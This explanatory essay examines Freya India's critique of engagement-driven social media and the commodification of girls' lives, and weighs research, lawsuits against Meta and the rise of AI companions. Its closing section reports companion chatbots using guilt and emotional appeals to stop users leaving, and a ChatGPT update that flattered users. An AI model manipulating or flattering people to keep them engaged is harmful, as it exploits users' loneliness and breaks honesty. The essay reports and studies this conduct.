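# Freya India on Engagement-Driven Technology and the Commodification of Connection

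## Who Freya India is and what she means by commodification

Freya India, born in 1999, is a British essayist who writes about Generation Z girls (born from about 1996 to 2010) and how the internet affected their adolescence. Her Substack newsletter, GIRLS, passed 50,000 subscribers in September 2025, she announced there. In April 2024 she joined the team of Jonathan Haidt, the social psychologist whose book *The Anxious Generation* argues that adults overprotected her generation in the real world and underprotected it online, and became a staff writer for his newsletter After Babel. Her first book, *GIRLS®: Generation Z and the Commodification of Everything*, came out in Britain on 26 February 2026 and in the United States that May. It combines memoir, survey figures and examples from social media in six chapters: Filtered, Diagnosed, Documented, Disconnected, Detached and "Empowered". Each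 chapter takes up one common anxiety of adolescent girls, from faces and bodies to reputation, status, friendship and romance, according to Swift Press' *GIRLS®* (2026), the British publisher's page for the book.

India began the writing behind the book in 2021 to work out why she felt "so anxious and alone" (Mavuram, 2026, *Internet and Its Discontents*). Social media apps had reached her and her friends when they were ten or eleven, "and everything got worse", she writes in a line quoted in Kirkus Reviews' *GIRLS®*. She concluded that girls have turned from people into products. How plausible this is depends first on how free apps make money.

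### How attention becomes income

Most social media apps are free to use because advertisers pay for them. A company's income therefore depends on how many people open the app, how many adverts each person sees, and how much advertisers pay for each advert. Longer visits mean more adverts. Prospect's review *21st-century girls* (2026) cites a 2020 report that a teenager scrolling through Instagram would see an advert every ten seconds. At that rate, staying for 40 minutes instead of 30 raises the number of adverts from 180 to 240. Information about the viewer can also raise the price of an advert, since a maker of acne cream will pay more to reach people who worry about their skin.

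Companies manage all this by counting what is usually called engagement: time spent, clicks, replies, likes and return visits. These counts record what a person did but not why, so half an hour spent laughing at a friend's jokes counts the same as half an hour spent comparing one's stomach with a stranger's. In her February 2026 interview with the British show TRIGGERnometry, India recalls that her apps at first showed posts in the order people made them, and later chose posts by "what you lingered over, what you watched twice" (transcript in The Singju Post, 2026). Software that chooses posts this way is called a recommender algorithm, and her phrase for its effect on a worried girl is the algorithmic conveyor belt. Even Mavuram, whose review of the book is scathing, accepts the economic premise, writing that the advertising model rewards behaviour that does well on algorithms, "to the detriment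 of fostering human connection".

### Three kinds of sale

Konstantin Kisin, one of the show's hosts, asked India what "commodified" means. She described a girl who packages herself for Instagram at twelve, displays herself on a dating app a few years later, and manages a personal brand in her twenties. "You're constantly marketing and selling yourself," she said. The word ordinarily has a wider meaning, which is to buy, sell or market something that nobody made for sale, such as a friendship or a girl's picture of herself. India also uses it more broadly than her answer suggests, to cover at least three different transactions.

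In one form of commodification, companies sell things to a girl because she is worried. Jewish Journal's *When Everything Becomes a Product, Including Girlhood* quotes the book's description of adolescent insecurities "amplified and commodified" through "a barrage of products, services, pills, and procedures". In a second form, companies sell the girl's attention, and what they know about her, to somebody else. India writes that her generation thought posting was for friends and family, "when really it was about sharing our data with companies" (The Gospel Coalition's review quotes the full passage). In a third, the girl markets herself. India sums up the whole condition by saying that girls became "both the consumers and the consumed", a phrase that appears in Publishers Weekly's *Girls®*.

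A holiday photo shows how the three fit together. Italia (2026), in *Doomscrolling into Adulthood*, another review of the book, lists holidays that "turn into photo shoots for Instagram" among the ways online life degrades the real thing. Suppose a fifteen-year-old girl poses on a beach while her mother, whom the book would liken to a tripod, takes the picture. Before posting it, the girl or her parent pays for an app that slims her waist. The app's maker is selling to her, and she buys because she is worried about her body. Once she posts the picture, her classmates see it in a feed where Meta, which owns Instagram, sells advertisers the slots between posts. The girl has no part in that deal, but her picture gives Meta free material that keeps her classmates looking. Meta sells their attention, and hers too when she returns to check her likes. She has also offered a version of herself to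 an audience in return for likes and followers.

No money changes hands in that last exchange, and for most girls none ever will. The app's fee and Meta's advertising are sales recorded in company accounts, whereas "selling yourself" is a metaphor. It becomes literal only if the girl gains enough followers for a swimwear brand to pay her. She is then selling her classmates' attention, much as Meta does.

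The three can also occur separately. A girl who edits a photograph and frames it for her bedroom has bought something without marketing anything. One who scrolls for an hour and never posts gives Meta an hour of her attention to sell, but doesn't display herself. A site with no adverts and nothing to buy could still put a score under every face.

India's best-known line, "we are the product," combines two senses of commodification. Critics of free online services have long said that users who don't pay are the product, meaning that their attention is sold. India mostly means the girl's own performance. Anyone can check how Meta earns its income, but the claim that a girl comes to regard herself as merchandise is about her mind and needs a different sort of evidence.

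### The self as product

India's essay "You Don't Need To Document Everything", subtitled "Stop selling your life off so cheaply to strangers", went viral in January 2024. It started from a video of hundreds of people in Paris holding up their phones to record the New Year's Eve fireworks. India doubts that people film such moments to remember them, as they say they do. *We document our whole lives online, but is it even worth it* (Jibril, 2024) reproduces her argument that they will probably never watch the clip again, and that if they post it, "that's not for memories; it's for attention". People who sell their lives this way give up time, and India thinks that if her generation regrets anything, it will be the hours spent "documenting and editing and filtering and marketing ourselves".

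Jibril compares this to what Nathan Jurgenson, writing in *The Atlantic* in 2012, called the "Facebook Eye", the habit of scanning one's own experience for the moment that would draw the most comments and likes. The idea describes quite precisely how people come to judge what is worth doing by a company's measure of engagement.

But Jibril also found people who knowingly sell their private lives. Lohanny Santos, who has two degrees and speaks three languages, filmed herself crying in New York after handing her CV to coffee shops for minimum-wage jobs. "I know I'm sacrificing my privacy," she told Jibril, and said she did it to make a life for herself. Her case counts against India's suspicion that people post mainly for attention, but less against India's claim that they sell their lives "cheaply". The comedian Brendon Lemon, whom Jibril also quotes, has friends with more than a million followers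 who can barely pay their bills.

In June 2025, India turned from photographs to character in GIRLS's *Nobody Has A Personality Anymore*, subtitled "We are products with labels". She complains that the language of therapy has replaced the affectionate words people once had for each other. Someone who is always late is now said to have ADHD, where a family might once have called her scattered and loved her for it. A shy girl who blushes the way her mother does is called autistic, and generous people are called "people-pleasers".

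India links diagnosis to commodification by arguing that young people now spend their most carefree years "categorising themselves for companies and advertisers". In the TRIGGERnometry interview, she gives the example of a girl who decides at thirteen that she has a mental health problem, builds an account around it, and still finds herself in that category at twenty. Prospect's reviewer explains that when people are reduced to a type, brands can advertise to them more easily, and they can more easily sell themselves to others as a product.

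India's argument is looser here than with the holiday photographs. She cites a 2024 survey in which 72% of Generation Z girls called mental health challenges an important part of their identity, against 27% of baby-boomer men. The two groups differ in both age and sex, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap is due to generation. A person can also count an illness as part of who she is without any company making money from it. India grants that a diagnosis brings some young people relief, "but fewer than we think", and gives no figure. The book's wording is more careful, because "the marketization and medicalization of normal negative emotions" covers two different things. Commodification is the right word when a label leads a girl to sign up for paid online therapy, but a label that only changes how a family talks about a quiet child is an example of medicalisation.

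### Friendship and love as products

After Haidt asked India to join his team, his chief researcher, Zach Rausch, asked her to explain why she cared about the cause. Her answer, "A Time We Never Knew" (April 2024), is about *anemoia*, nostalgia for a time one never lived through. She had noticed people her age commenting on videos of 1990s high schools. One video had nearly 30,000 comments, many from people not yet born when it was filmed. She thinks they miss friendship, family, love and a sense of their own worth, all of which, in her view, apps have "recast and commodified."

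Commodification is easiest to see in love. India says her generation never knew falling in love "without swiping and subscription models", and dating apps do charge for access to possible partners, who also advertise themselves to one another. It is harder to see in friendship, because nobody on Snapchat buys a friend. India's example is the Snapstreak, the app's count of consecutive days on which two people have sent each other pictures, which is lost if they miss a day. To keep a streak alive, both friends must open the app every day, and the company wants to count those daily visits. It sells the visits rather than the friendship, which gives the friends a reason to return. In her other example, friends use each other "like props to look popular on Instagram", so each uses the other to market themselves.

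She then looks ahead to Generation Alpha, the children born after 2010, who are "on track to never know friendship without AI chatbots". India says she can "only imagine" this, and she gives no date. The prediction is fairly modest as worded, because she says only that chatbots will always have been around, not that they will replace friends. By the time of the book, she had sharpened it into an accusation that the companies that "hollowed out our friendships" now sell the substitutes. These are AI companions, chatbots that people use as friends or partners.

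The essay's evidence is testimony. In a postscript, Haidt calls India an eyewitness and argues that such accounts are a kind of causal evidence. The accounts show that the grief exists, but people who seek out a nostalgic video and comment on it are a poor guide to how common it is.

Mavuram objects instead to the book's scope. She writes that it repeatedly discusses divorce and the decline of religion and neighbourhood, but never explains what these have to do with the commodification of everything. In interviews, India explains that when parents and communities withdraw, companies sell a replacement. "If you don't teach your daughter what she's worth, Instagram will," she told TRIGGERnometry. She described an advert for Talkspace, an online therapy company, in which a girl asks a boy about his crush and his maths test, he doesn't want to talk, and she suggests he text his therapist. In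 an advert for its rival BetterHelp, a father recommends a walk in the sun and a caption labels his advice unhelpful. If India describes the adverts accurately, they are good evidence that companies compete with families and friends for a place in a girl's life, and profit when parents and communities withdraw. They don't show who caused that withdrawal, so Mavuram's objection still stands on that point.

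### The objection that this is nothing new

Kisin objected that people with something to sell have always treated women as a product and profited from their insecurities, so perhaps only the power of the technology has changed. India agreed with much of this. She called the anxieties "age-old" and said other generations of women would say that men and markets objectified them too.

India replies that the difference is partly one of degree. She writes in her book that digital technology has magnified the old anxieties "to such an extreme that they have become unmanageable", as quoted in the Fairer Disputations review *Systemic Problems Can Have Individual Solutions*. She also thinks commodification has spread, and told Kisin that every experience of growing up, from a changing body to a first date, is now "commodified and intruded upon by the market". Finally, she claims a difference in kind,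 because companies sold earlier women products and procedures, "but we are the product".

The claim of a difference in kind is the weaker one. Magazines and commercial television made money by selling their audiences' attention long before Instagram. Self-display isn't new either. Prospect's reviewer recalls John Berger's *Ways of Seeing*, from the 1970s, which describes women as split between surveyor and surveyed, always watching themselves as men will see them.

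She has a stronger case about the degree of commodification. In *Freya India* (2026), their write-up of the interview, TRIGGERnometry's hosts point out that older media had no real knowledge of their users. Magazine publishers printed the same advert for every reader and never learned who had stared at it.

Katherine Dee, who studies internet culture, wrote in *The Dispatch* that the book contains nothing a thoughtful person with a phone couldn't see. That is a criticism of the book, and the phenomenon it describes could still be new even if widely noticed. The Fairer Disputations reviewer replies that many parents haven't noticed, and gives the example of a girl who reads a friend's message, leaves it unanswered, and posts publicly so that the friend will know. Zoe Strimpel, whose book *Good Slut* was reviewed alongside India's in *Prospect*, disputes that the growing role of markets in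 women's lives is a loss. She summarizes her view as "Freer markets, freer women", arguing that women who could earn and choose no longer had to depend on a household. India could accept most of that history, since she objects to girls marketing themselves much more than to women earning a living.

India judges whether a problem is new by whether adults can offer advice about it. In the introduction to the book, quoted in The European Conservative's *Freya India*, she calls her generation's problems "painfully familiar and yet agonisingly different", and says the adults who told her it was nothing new "had no advice to give". One example is Ask.fm, a site for anonymous questions that was a large part of her childhood. Pupils at a school would ask one another who the ugliest girl was, or rank who had the worst body. A mother may well remember a cruel remark in the playground, but a girl on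 Ask.fm could reread the remark about her, as could everyone else at school, and she had no way to take it down.

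## India's account of how feeds profit from insecurity

India's better-known argument is about feeds, which can hurt a girl without anybody meaning to, unlike the cruelty on Ask.fm, which came from other pupils. *Algorithms Hijacked My Generation. I Fear For Gen Alpha*, her November 2023 essay for After Babel, explains how the algorithmic conveyor belt works. A girl who shows the slightest interest or fear, even by hovering over a post "for half a second", gets more of the same and then something stronger, until she is looking at products that promise to fix her.

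### The girl born in 1999

India describes an imaginary girl born in 1999, the year India herself was born. Instagram arrives when the girl is twelve, and she and her friends use it to share sunsets and candid photos. Then she discovers FaceTune, an app for retouching selfies, and everyone she follows starts to look perfect. She smooths her skin and reshapes her nose and jaw, and by sixteen she despises her natural face. In 2016 Instagram replaces its chronological feed with a ranked one and begins showing her beautiful strangers, "selecting the ones that make you feel the most insecure". She then sees adverts for Botox, fillers and Brazilian butt lifts. TikTok comes out when she is eighteen and tracks her faster. One editing app leads to another, and then to a nose job at a nearby clinic. In her twenties she has changed her face and perhaps her body, and she still hates how she looks.

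India's dates are roughly right. Instagram launched in October 2010, when a girl born in 1999 was ten or eleven, and FaceTune came out in 2013, a year earlier than India says. Instagram did start ranking its feed in 2016, and TikTok reached users outside China in 2017.

The order of events is a bigger problem for India's account than the occasional wrong year. The girl she describes hates her face by sixteen, in about 2015, but Instagram's ranked feed came a year later. As India tells it, the damage began with friends' retouched photographs in an unranked feed, so the algorithm could have made it worse but didn't start it.

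India gives mental health as a parallel case. YouTube stars began, tentatively, to talk about their anxiety. She remembers hearing them when she was twelve or thirteen, which she places in the mid-2010s, though her age puts it nearer 2012. Platforms then rewarded sensational posts, so influencers began live-streaming their panic attacks. After TikTok arrived, strangers began telling viewers that they might be ill too, citing symptoms as vague as being easily distracted. Finally, adverts offered an online therapy app, medication delivered to the door, or ADHD merchandise. In her book, as Mavuram quotes it, India adds that influencers who promoted psychiatric drugs "are advertisers; they are always selling something", and that by the late 2010s medication companies were looking for people to sponsor.

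India doesn't claim that algorithms explain all of this. Her claim is that they explain why everything "feels so extreme".

### The argument in steps

Without the girl, the argument runs like this:

1. A company that sells advertising earns more when people pay attention for longer.
2. Distressing or extreme posts hold attention better than pleasant ones.
3. Recommender software picks up what each user lingers over, including whatever she is insecure about.
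4. Businesses pay to reach her at that weak point.
5. So platforms and advertisers profit from keeping her insecure.

All of this can happen without anyone at Instagram wanting girls to be unhappy, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose an app has two clips to show to 100 girls. In one, a dog falls off a sofa, and every girl watches for 10 seconds. The other explains how to tell if your nose is too big. Seventy girls swipe it away after 2 seconds, but thirty who already worry about their noses replay it and watch for 50 seconds. The nose clip averages 16.4 seconds per girl, compared with 10 for the dog clip, so a rule that favours whatever people watch longest will select the nose clip.

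With a record of each girl's habits, the software can raise average viewing further, to 22 seconds, by showing the dog clip to the seventy and the nose clip to the thirty. Most of the girls now have a pleasant feed while the other thirty get nose clips, although the software measures only viewing time.

The figures depend on worried girls watching for longer and coming back. If the thirty felt so bad that they deleted the app, showing them the clip would lose the company visits, and therefore money, over a whole year. Whether upsetting content is profitable therefore has to be measured.

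### What feeds favour, and who pays

Few people dispute that social media companies make money from attention. Meta's revenue in 2025 was $201 billion (Newsday, 2026), and *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine*, Kopp's 2026 statement for the campaign group Center for Digital Democracy, says nearly all its money comes from advertising. Ranking also keeps people on the apps longer, as companies want. In a 2023 paper in *Science*, Andrew Guess and colleagues reported moving a random group of consenting American adults from ranked to chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram for three months around the 2020 election. The group spent substantially less time on the apps.

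It is less clear whether ranking favours distressing posts. In the same experiment, Facebook users saw less uncivil content in the chronological feed, as India would expect, but users of both apps saw more content from untrustworthy sources. Smitha Milli and colleagues (2025) compared the tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking chose with those the same users would have seen in chronological order. Anger appeared in 62% of the political tweets the ranking chose, against 52% of those in the chronological timeline, and users did not prefer the political tweets it chose. That is good evidence that ranking by clicks and likes can push up material people don't want. But the study looked at adults and political content. A girl comparing her waist with a stranger's feels something closer to shame than anger, and shame may not hold attention in the same way.

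Audits with invented teenagers come closer to India's case. For *Deadly by Design* (2022), the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate opened TikTok accounts in four countries with a stated age of 13. Its researchers paused on videos about body image and mental health and liked them. TikTok recommended suicide-related content within 2.6 minutes and content about eating disorders within eight. TikTok objected that real people don't behave this way, and a researcher who likes every video on one subject is indeed signaling a wish for more of it. The audit used too few accounts to show how common such feeds are, but it does show that the software responded to a sign of worry within minutes and had no built-in tendency to steer a 13-year-old elsewhere.

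In June 2026, Meta said that posts on nutrition, weightlifting or coping with anxiety can help teenagers but should be balanced with other things "rather than shown repeatedly", Gizmodo reported. Meta also said it was testing ways to limit these posts, which suggests that its feeds did not already provide that balance.

Some of the evidence about advertisers is strong. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission accused the online therapy company BetterHelp of giving Facebook customers' email addresses and revealing that they had been in therapy, so that Facebook could find similar people to advertise to. BetterHelp paid $7.8 million to settle, without admitting wrongdoing. India's remark that platforms can identify when users feel "insecure" or "worthless" traces back to a document leaked from Facebook's Australian office in 2017. Facebook replied that it offered no tool for targeting people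 by their emotional state.

India now puts the point more sharply, saying in TRIGGERnometry's write-up of her 2026 interview, "If you delete a selfie, they'll send you an ad for a beauty product." Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive, told a US Senate committee in 2025 that the company had let advertisers target teenage girls this way. Meta said her testimony was false. Since 2021 Meta has also barred advertisers from targeting under-18s by their interests. That rule came too late for the girl in India's example, and it doesn't stop influencers from reaching 15-year-olds with discount codes in posts they haven't paid to promote.

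### Whether girls end up worse off

A feed could find and profit from a girl's insecurity without doing her lasting harm. For evidence of harm, India relies on internal research that *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021, from documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen had taken from Facebook. Haidt and Rausch (2026) give the main figures in *Social media is harming adolescents*, a chapter of the World Happiness Report. In a study across six countries, one in three teenage girls said Instagram made their body image issues worse, while 22% said it improved them. In a survey of 50,590 users in ten countries, 37% of teenage girls often or always saw posts that made them feel worse about their bodies, compared with 26% of users overall.

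Facebook replied in 2021 that the "one in three" figure applied only to girls who already had body image problems. That correction is fair, although girls who already feel bad about their bodies are the ones India says feeds exploit. A bigger weakness is that neither survey had a comparison group. A girl can accurately report that she felt worse after scrolling but not know how she would have felt that year without Instagram.

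Independent surveys are equally mixed. In the 2024 Pew survey that Haidt and Rausch cite, 25% of American teenage girls said social media harmed their mental health and 50% said it hurt their sleep. Among teenagers of both sexes, 74% said it made them feel more connected to their friends' lives. Haidt and Rausch reply that many teenagers would report benefits from alcohol too. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks the benefits prove the apps are safe, but it doesn't measure the harm.

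Researchers who have tried to measure the effect of digital technology on young people's well-being have often found it small. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski (2019) analysed surveys of 355,358 adolescents and found that use of digital technology explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. Reviewing Haidt's book in *Nature* in 2024, the psychologist Candice Odgers argued that hundreds of researchers had looked for large effects and mostly found none, small ones or a mixture. Where heavy use and depression go together, she thinks it is often because young people who are already struggling use the apps more. According to Haidt's review in the Taipei Times (2025) of a book published that year by Nick Clegg, who ran Meta's global affairs until 2025, Clegg accepts that teenage mental health declined as social media spread but says the two merely correlate.

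Experiments address that problem because researchers decide who gives up the app. Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2025) reported two large experiments on American adults, one with 19,857 Facebook users and the other with 15,585 Instagram users. Some people deactivated their accounts for the six weeks before the 2020 election, while a comparison group did so for only the first of those weeks. On an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, those who stayed off Facebook improved by 0.060 standard deviations more than the comparison group, and those who stayed off Instagram by 0.041. The Instagram improvement would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd.

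Studies with weaker designs have found larger effects. In a 2025 study in *JAMA Network Open*, 295 people aged 18 to 24 cut back on social media for a week, and their depression symptoms fell by 24.8% and their anxiety symptoms by 16.1%. The participants had chosen to cut back and knew what the researchers hoped to see, and there was no control group, so some of the improvement would probably have happened anyway.

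India's account could still be right despite such small average effects. In the invented example, a feed that shows seventy girls dogs and thirty girls noses may seriously harm some of the thirty and hardly move the average. Allcott and colleagues found a hint of this pattern, since women under 25 accounted for the Instagram effect, but the analysis was exploratory and the women were adults. Experiments of this kind also don't measure what would happen if a girl's friends quit at the same time, because someone who quits alone gives up her social life along with the app. A small average therefore doesn't prove that feeds are safe. But none of this is evidence that a large group of girls has been badly harmed, and India writes as though most of her generation were affected.

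Haidt and Rausch separate two questions that India tends to blur: whether social media is safe for a teenager using it now, and whether its spread caused the rise in adolescent mental illness that began in the 2010s. They answer no to the first and yes to the second, but concede that the second, historical claim is harder to prove and that today's surveys and experiments cannot settle it alone. India makes a historical claim when she calls feeds "the driving force behind much of Gen Z's growing and global mental health crisis", so she is relying on the weaker evidence.

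### The Los Angeles verdict

On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a 20-year-old woman whom the court called KGM. She said she started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and was on social media "all day long" as a child. The jury awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta bearing 70% of the responsibility (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable*, Associated Press). Nine of the twelve jurors had to agree on each claim, and two consistently dissented.

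KGM's lawyers had to prove only that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm. Meta blamed a turbulent home life and said none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. Even if Meta was right, the companies' negligence could still have been a substantial factor, since such a factor need not be the only one or the main one.

The verdict supports only part of India's account. American law protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so the judge told jurors to ignore the content KGM had seen. Her lawyers focused instead on features that keep people on an app, such as endless feeds, autoplay and notifications. When Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused the companies a new trial in June, she wrote that there was substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed KGM "regardless of any of the content found on that platform", according to *Google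 and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit* (Sunil, 2026). India's conveyor belt depends on content to carry a girl from make-up tutorials to surgery, and the jury did not have to decide whether that happens. The jury did accept that the companies designed their products in ways they knew, or should have known, were dangerous to minors, which supports India's claim that apps are "engineered to be maximally addictive".

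ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reported that Meta filed its appeal in July and that YouTube said it would follow. No second jury has tested a young user's claims in Los Angeles. The next two teenagers chosen for trial settled or dropped their cases, as did those after them, first against Meta and then against Snap. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reported the Meta settlement on 30 October, and CBS News' *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial* (2026) reported the one with Snap.

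The states' case against Meta came nearer to India's subject. It ended in August, a week into the trial, with a proposed settlement of up to $17 billion. The terms described in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) include a ban on under-18s using filters that imitate cosmetic procedures, and an option for them to have a feed that no algorithm has personalised. Filters and personalised feeds are two of the stages in the life of the girl born in 1999. But Meta's agreement to remove a filter as part of a settlement is not a finding that the filter did harm.

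### Who chooses what a girl sees

India raises one objection herself, which she attributes to Clegg. In *You and the Algorithm*, Clegg (2021) complained that critics portray people as "powerless victims, robbed of their free will". He argued that the feed is a partnership. In the passage that SmartCompany reprinted, he told Facebook users that it is "shaped heavily by your choices and actions", because it consists mainly of posts from friends, pages and groups they have chosen to follow.

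That description is now badly out of date. In November 2025 a federal judge, ruling for Meta in an antitrust case, found that Americans spend only 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram looking at posts from friends. They spend most of the rest watching videos from strangers that the software has picked.

In her reply, India grants that users have "some personal agency", but argues that "a 12-year-old's mind is no match for a giant corporation" that uses advanced AI to manipulate her. This argument works well for twelve-year-olds but less well for the girl in India's own example, who is eighteen or older when she books the nose job. The reply also leaves out that India and Clegg agree that the feed responds to what the user does. They differ over what should count as a choice. A girl who follows an account has decided to do so, but she may stare for an extra second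 at a thinner girl's stomach while wishing she could look away, and the software records that action too. Clegg's phrase "choices and actions" doesn't distinguish between the two.

In a 2023 study that Haidt and Rausch describe, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked American college students how much money they would want in exchange for giving up an app for a month. The average was $47 for Instagram and $59 for TikTok. When the researchers asked about a month in which most other students on campus would leave too, the average fell below zero, meaning that students would pay for it to happen. Someone can therefore choose to open Instagram every day and still wish that nobody had it. The result counts against Clegg, but it doesn't support India's view that users' minds are manipulated, because these students seem to understand their position well.

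Clegg has since moved somewhat closer to his critics. In a later interview with Thought Economics, he says that users of Instagram and Facebook can now turn off the ranking and ask why they are seeing a post, but he fears the equivalent controls for AI will "end up buried in the fine print". In Tech Policy Press, a response to his 2021 essay calls the empowered user a myth. A determined adult can use the controls to turn off the ranking, but a girl who doesn't know that her feed has changed is unlikely to look for them, and India says that for many girls the change "happened without them realizing it".

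### Posts and memories as evidence

India's essay offers little of the research above, relying on her own adolescence, videos, and cases such as Molly-Mae Hague, a British influencer who looked back at pictures of her altered face and asked, "Who was that girl?" Mavuram says the book has the same fault on a larger scale, with "a handful of studies taken out of context", many random posts, and no sign that India interviewed young women or questioned the companies. The Chicago Review of Books' *Exhaustive Research Gets Exhausting in "Girls®"* instead credits India with "mountains of data", but complains that she hardly engages with anyone who disagrees with her.

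Haidt, who had already called India an eyewitness, makes the fullest case for testimony like hers in his chapter with Rausch. They set it out like a trial in which Generation Z is the victim and identifies the culprit, and they say that they are arguing for the prosecution. They admit that a victim "could be mistaken or could be lying", so they look for corroboration from parents, teachers and company documents before turning to experiments. They ask readers to decide as a civil jury would, on the balance of probabilities, because wrongly delaying children's accounts would do little harm, while wrongly calling the apps safe could do a great deal.

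Testimony deserves some of this respect. Nobody would have thought to study whether girls move from retouching apps to surgeons unless somebody had described doing it. A woman who says she kept seeing an advert for lip filler for months is a reliable witness to that, but much less reliable about what she would have been like otherwise. The lower standard of proof doesn't solve this problem, because it is a rule for deciding what to do when the facts are uncertain. It may justify keeping a twelve-year-old off Instagram, but it doesn't make it more likely that Instagram explains her mother's worries about her.

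India's argument also raises a problem for her own posts. If feeds promote whatever is most extreme, the videos that reach her are extreme too, and a writer who learns about girls from TikTok will think girls are stranger and sadder than they are. Hague, for example, is famous for how she looks, and she had reasons to alter her face and then talk about it publicly that a schoolgirl with two hundred followers doesn't have.

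## AI companions and the sale of connection

India was writing about AI companions by September 2023, two months before her essay on feeds. The best-known examples then were apps such as Replika, Eva AI and Dream Girlfriend, whose users, mostly men, chose a partner's looks and personality.

### From AI girlfriends to imaginary friends

According to Best of AI's summary of *We Can't Compete With AI Girlfriends* (2023), India feared that men who got used to a partner who never judges them would find real intimacy disappointing. She also feared that women would feel they had to compete and that more would turn to cosmetic surgery. She didn't expect AI girlfriends to replace relationships altogether, and she hoped people would eventually reject artificial perfection, though perhaps only after it had done some damage.

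The fear about women is the weaker of the two. Girls see retouched faces on Instagram all day, but a man talks to his Replika in private, and his girlfriend may never see the face he designed. The assumption that the customers are men is also outdated. Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026) interviews Sara Megan Kay, who discovered Replika in 2021 and has an AI husband there named Jack.

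In a later After Babel essay, *We Live In Imaginary Worlds*, India widened the subject to therapy bots, a listening necklace called Friend, and SocialAI, an app where users post to an audience made up only of bots. She now worries most about shy children as customers. Apps for finding friends used to at least be sold on the pretence that they led to a meeting, she writes, and these products aren't. She distinguishes them from the companions children have always invented, writing that "my imaginary world wasn't trying to drag me anywhere" of her own paper figures and maps of made-up countries.

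India mainly argues in the essay that loneliness is useful because it hurts enough to make people go out and find one another. In her view, an AI companion dulls the pain "for a moment", so people stay in. Researchers can test this claim because it is about behaviour.

### Who sells the substitute

The industry's case for AI companions starts from the same loneliness. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said on the *Dwarkesh Podcast* in 2025 that the average American has three friends but "has demand" for fifteen. Freethought Blogs' *The danger of the increasing use of AI companions* (2026) reprints a passage from *The New Yorker* that pairs his remark with an interview with Eugenia Kuyda, Replika's founder. Kuyda thinks that defeating the forces that isolate people requires something stronger than those forces, and asks, "What's more powerful than A.I.?"

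Zuckerberg also said in the podcast that in-person company is better when people can have it, and that many can't. That is reasonable, but "demand" is ambiguous here. Someone who wants fifteen friends probably wants people who would visit her in hospital, and it doesn't follow that she wants chatbots.

India accuses companies of damaging friendship and now selling the replacement. The accusation fits Meta well, and also Snap, which put a chatbot called My AI at the top of Snapchat users' list of friends in 2023. It doesn't fit Replika or Character.AI, whose makers never ran the social networks of her adolescence. Her own essay also weakens the accusation, because it dates the first loss of community to the mid-1960s and names television, shopping malls and falling church attendance among the causes. If she is right, Meta can't have caused all the loneliness it now hopes to relieve.

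A weaker version of the claim holds up. Prindle Institute (2025) points out that there would be little demand for companions that relieve loneliness if people weren't lonely. Dentists depend on toothache in the same way, but people don't suspect them of causing it. The worry applies to sellers who earn more when their customers don't get better, and whether companion companies do depends on how they charge.

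### Adverts and subscriptions

Most of India's argument about feeds also applies to chatbots funded by adverts. Longer conversations leave room for more adverts, and a girl types out her worries, so the company no longer has to infer them from how long she hovers over a post. Since December 2025, Meta has in most countries used people's conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to choose the adverts and posts they see, though it says it leaves out subjects such as health, religion and politics. OpenAI began testing adverts in the free version of ChatGPT in February 2026, and said it would not optimise the product for time spent.

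One step of the argument changes for AI companions. India says feeds keep a worried girl engaged with posts that make her feel worse, whereas a companion keeps her engaged by making her feel better. Replika offers a partner who is "always on your side". The harm to look for is therefore that she gets less practice with people who disagree with her, which she may not recognize as harm.

A subscription app, unlike one funded by adverts, does not directly earn more when people spend more time on it. Suppose an app costs $10 a month, and one subscriber chats for ten minutes a day while another chats for three hours. Both pay $10, and the second costs the company more in computing. But the company does earn more the longer subscribers feel they need the app. If the first subscriber joins a running club, finds she no longer needs the app, and cancels after three months, she has paid $30. If the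 second is still lonely and subscribed three years later, she has paid $360. India's phrase "loneliness is too lucrative" therefore fits subscriptions better than adverts. A subscriber may also stay because the app is good for her, and the company's accounts would look the same.

Companion apps try to keep people talking. Claire Boine, a researcher who joined Replika to study it, received the message "I miss you. Can I send you a selfie?" within two minutes, according to the essay *Companion AI*. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues (2025) examined 1,200 goodbyes on six popular companion apps. In roughly four out of ten, the chatbot responded with an emotional appeal, such as guilt or a hint that the user would miss something. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies produced up to 14 times as much further engagement as a plain farewell, driven by curiosity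 and anger rather than enjoyment.

De Freitas and colleagues found no manipulative goodbyes on Flourish, one of the six apps, which suggests that such tactics are not inevitable. *Companion AI* argues that they are, because more use makes a customer more valuable. But De Freitas and colleagues also found that the tactics made people more inclined to quit the app, which makes them a bad choice for a company that depends on renewals. They may suit a company that depends on advertising, or one whose managers watch daily minutes and find out about cancellations later.

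General chatbots such as ChatGPT are a harder case for India's argument, since most people use them for purposes other than companionship. In a 2025 study by OpenAI and academic economists, only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concerned relationships or personal reflection. But a chatbot can become ingratiating without adverts and without anyone selling it as a friend. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users, and explained that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback such as thumbs-up clicks, which is close to the fault India finds in feeds.

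That August OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a model whose warm manner many users had grown attached to. They protested, and within days the company brought it back for paying subscribers, so people were now paying to keep a model they were attached to. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. A company with hundreds of millions of customers can lose the most attached ones without much harm to its business, but a companion app depends on them.

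### What happens to loneliness

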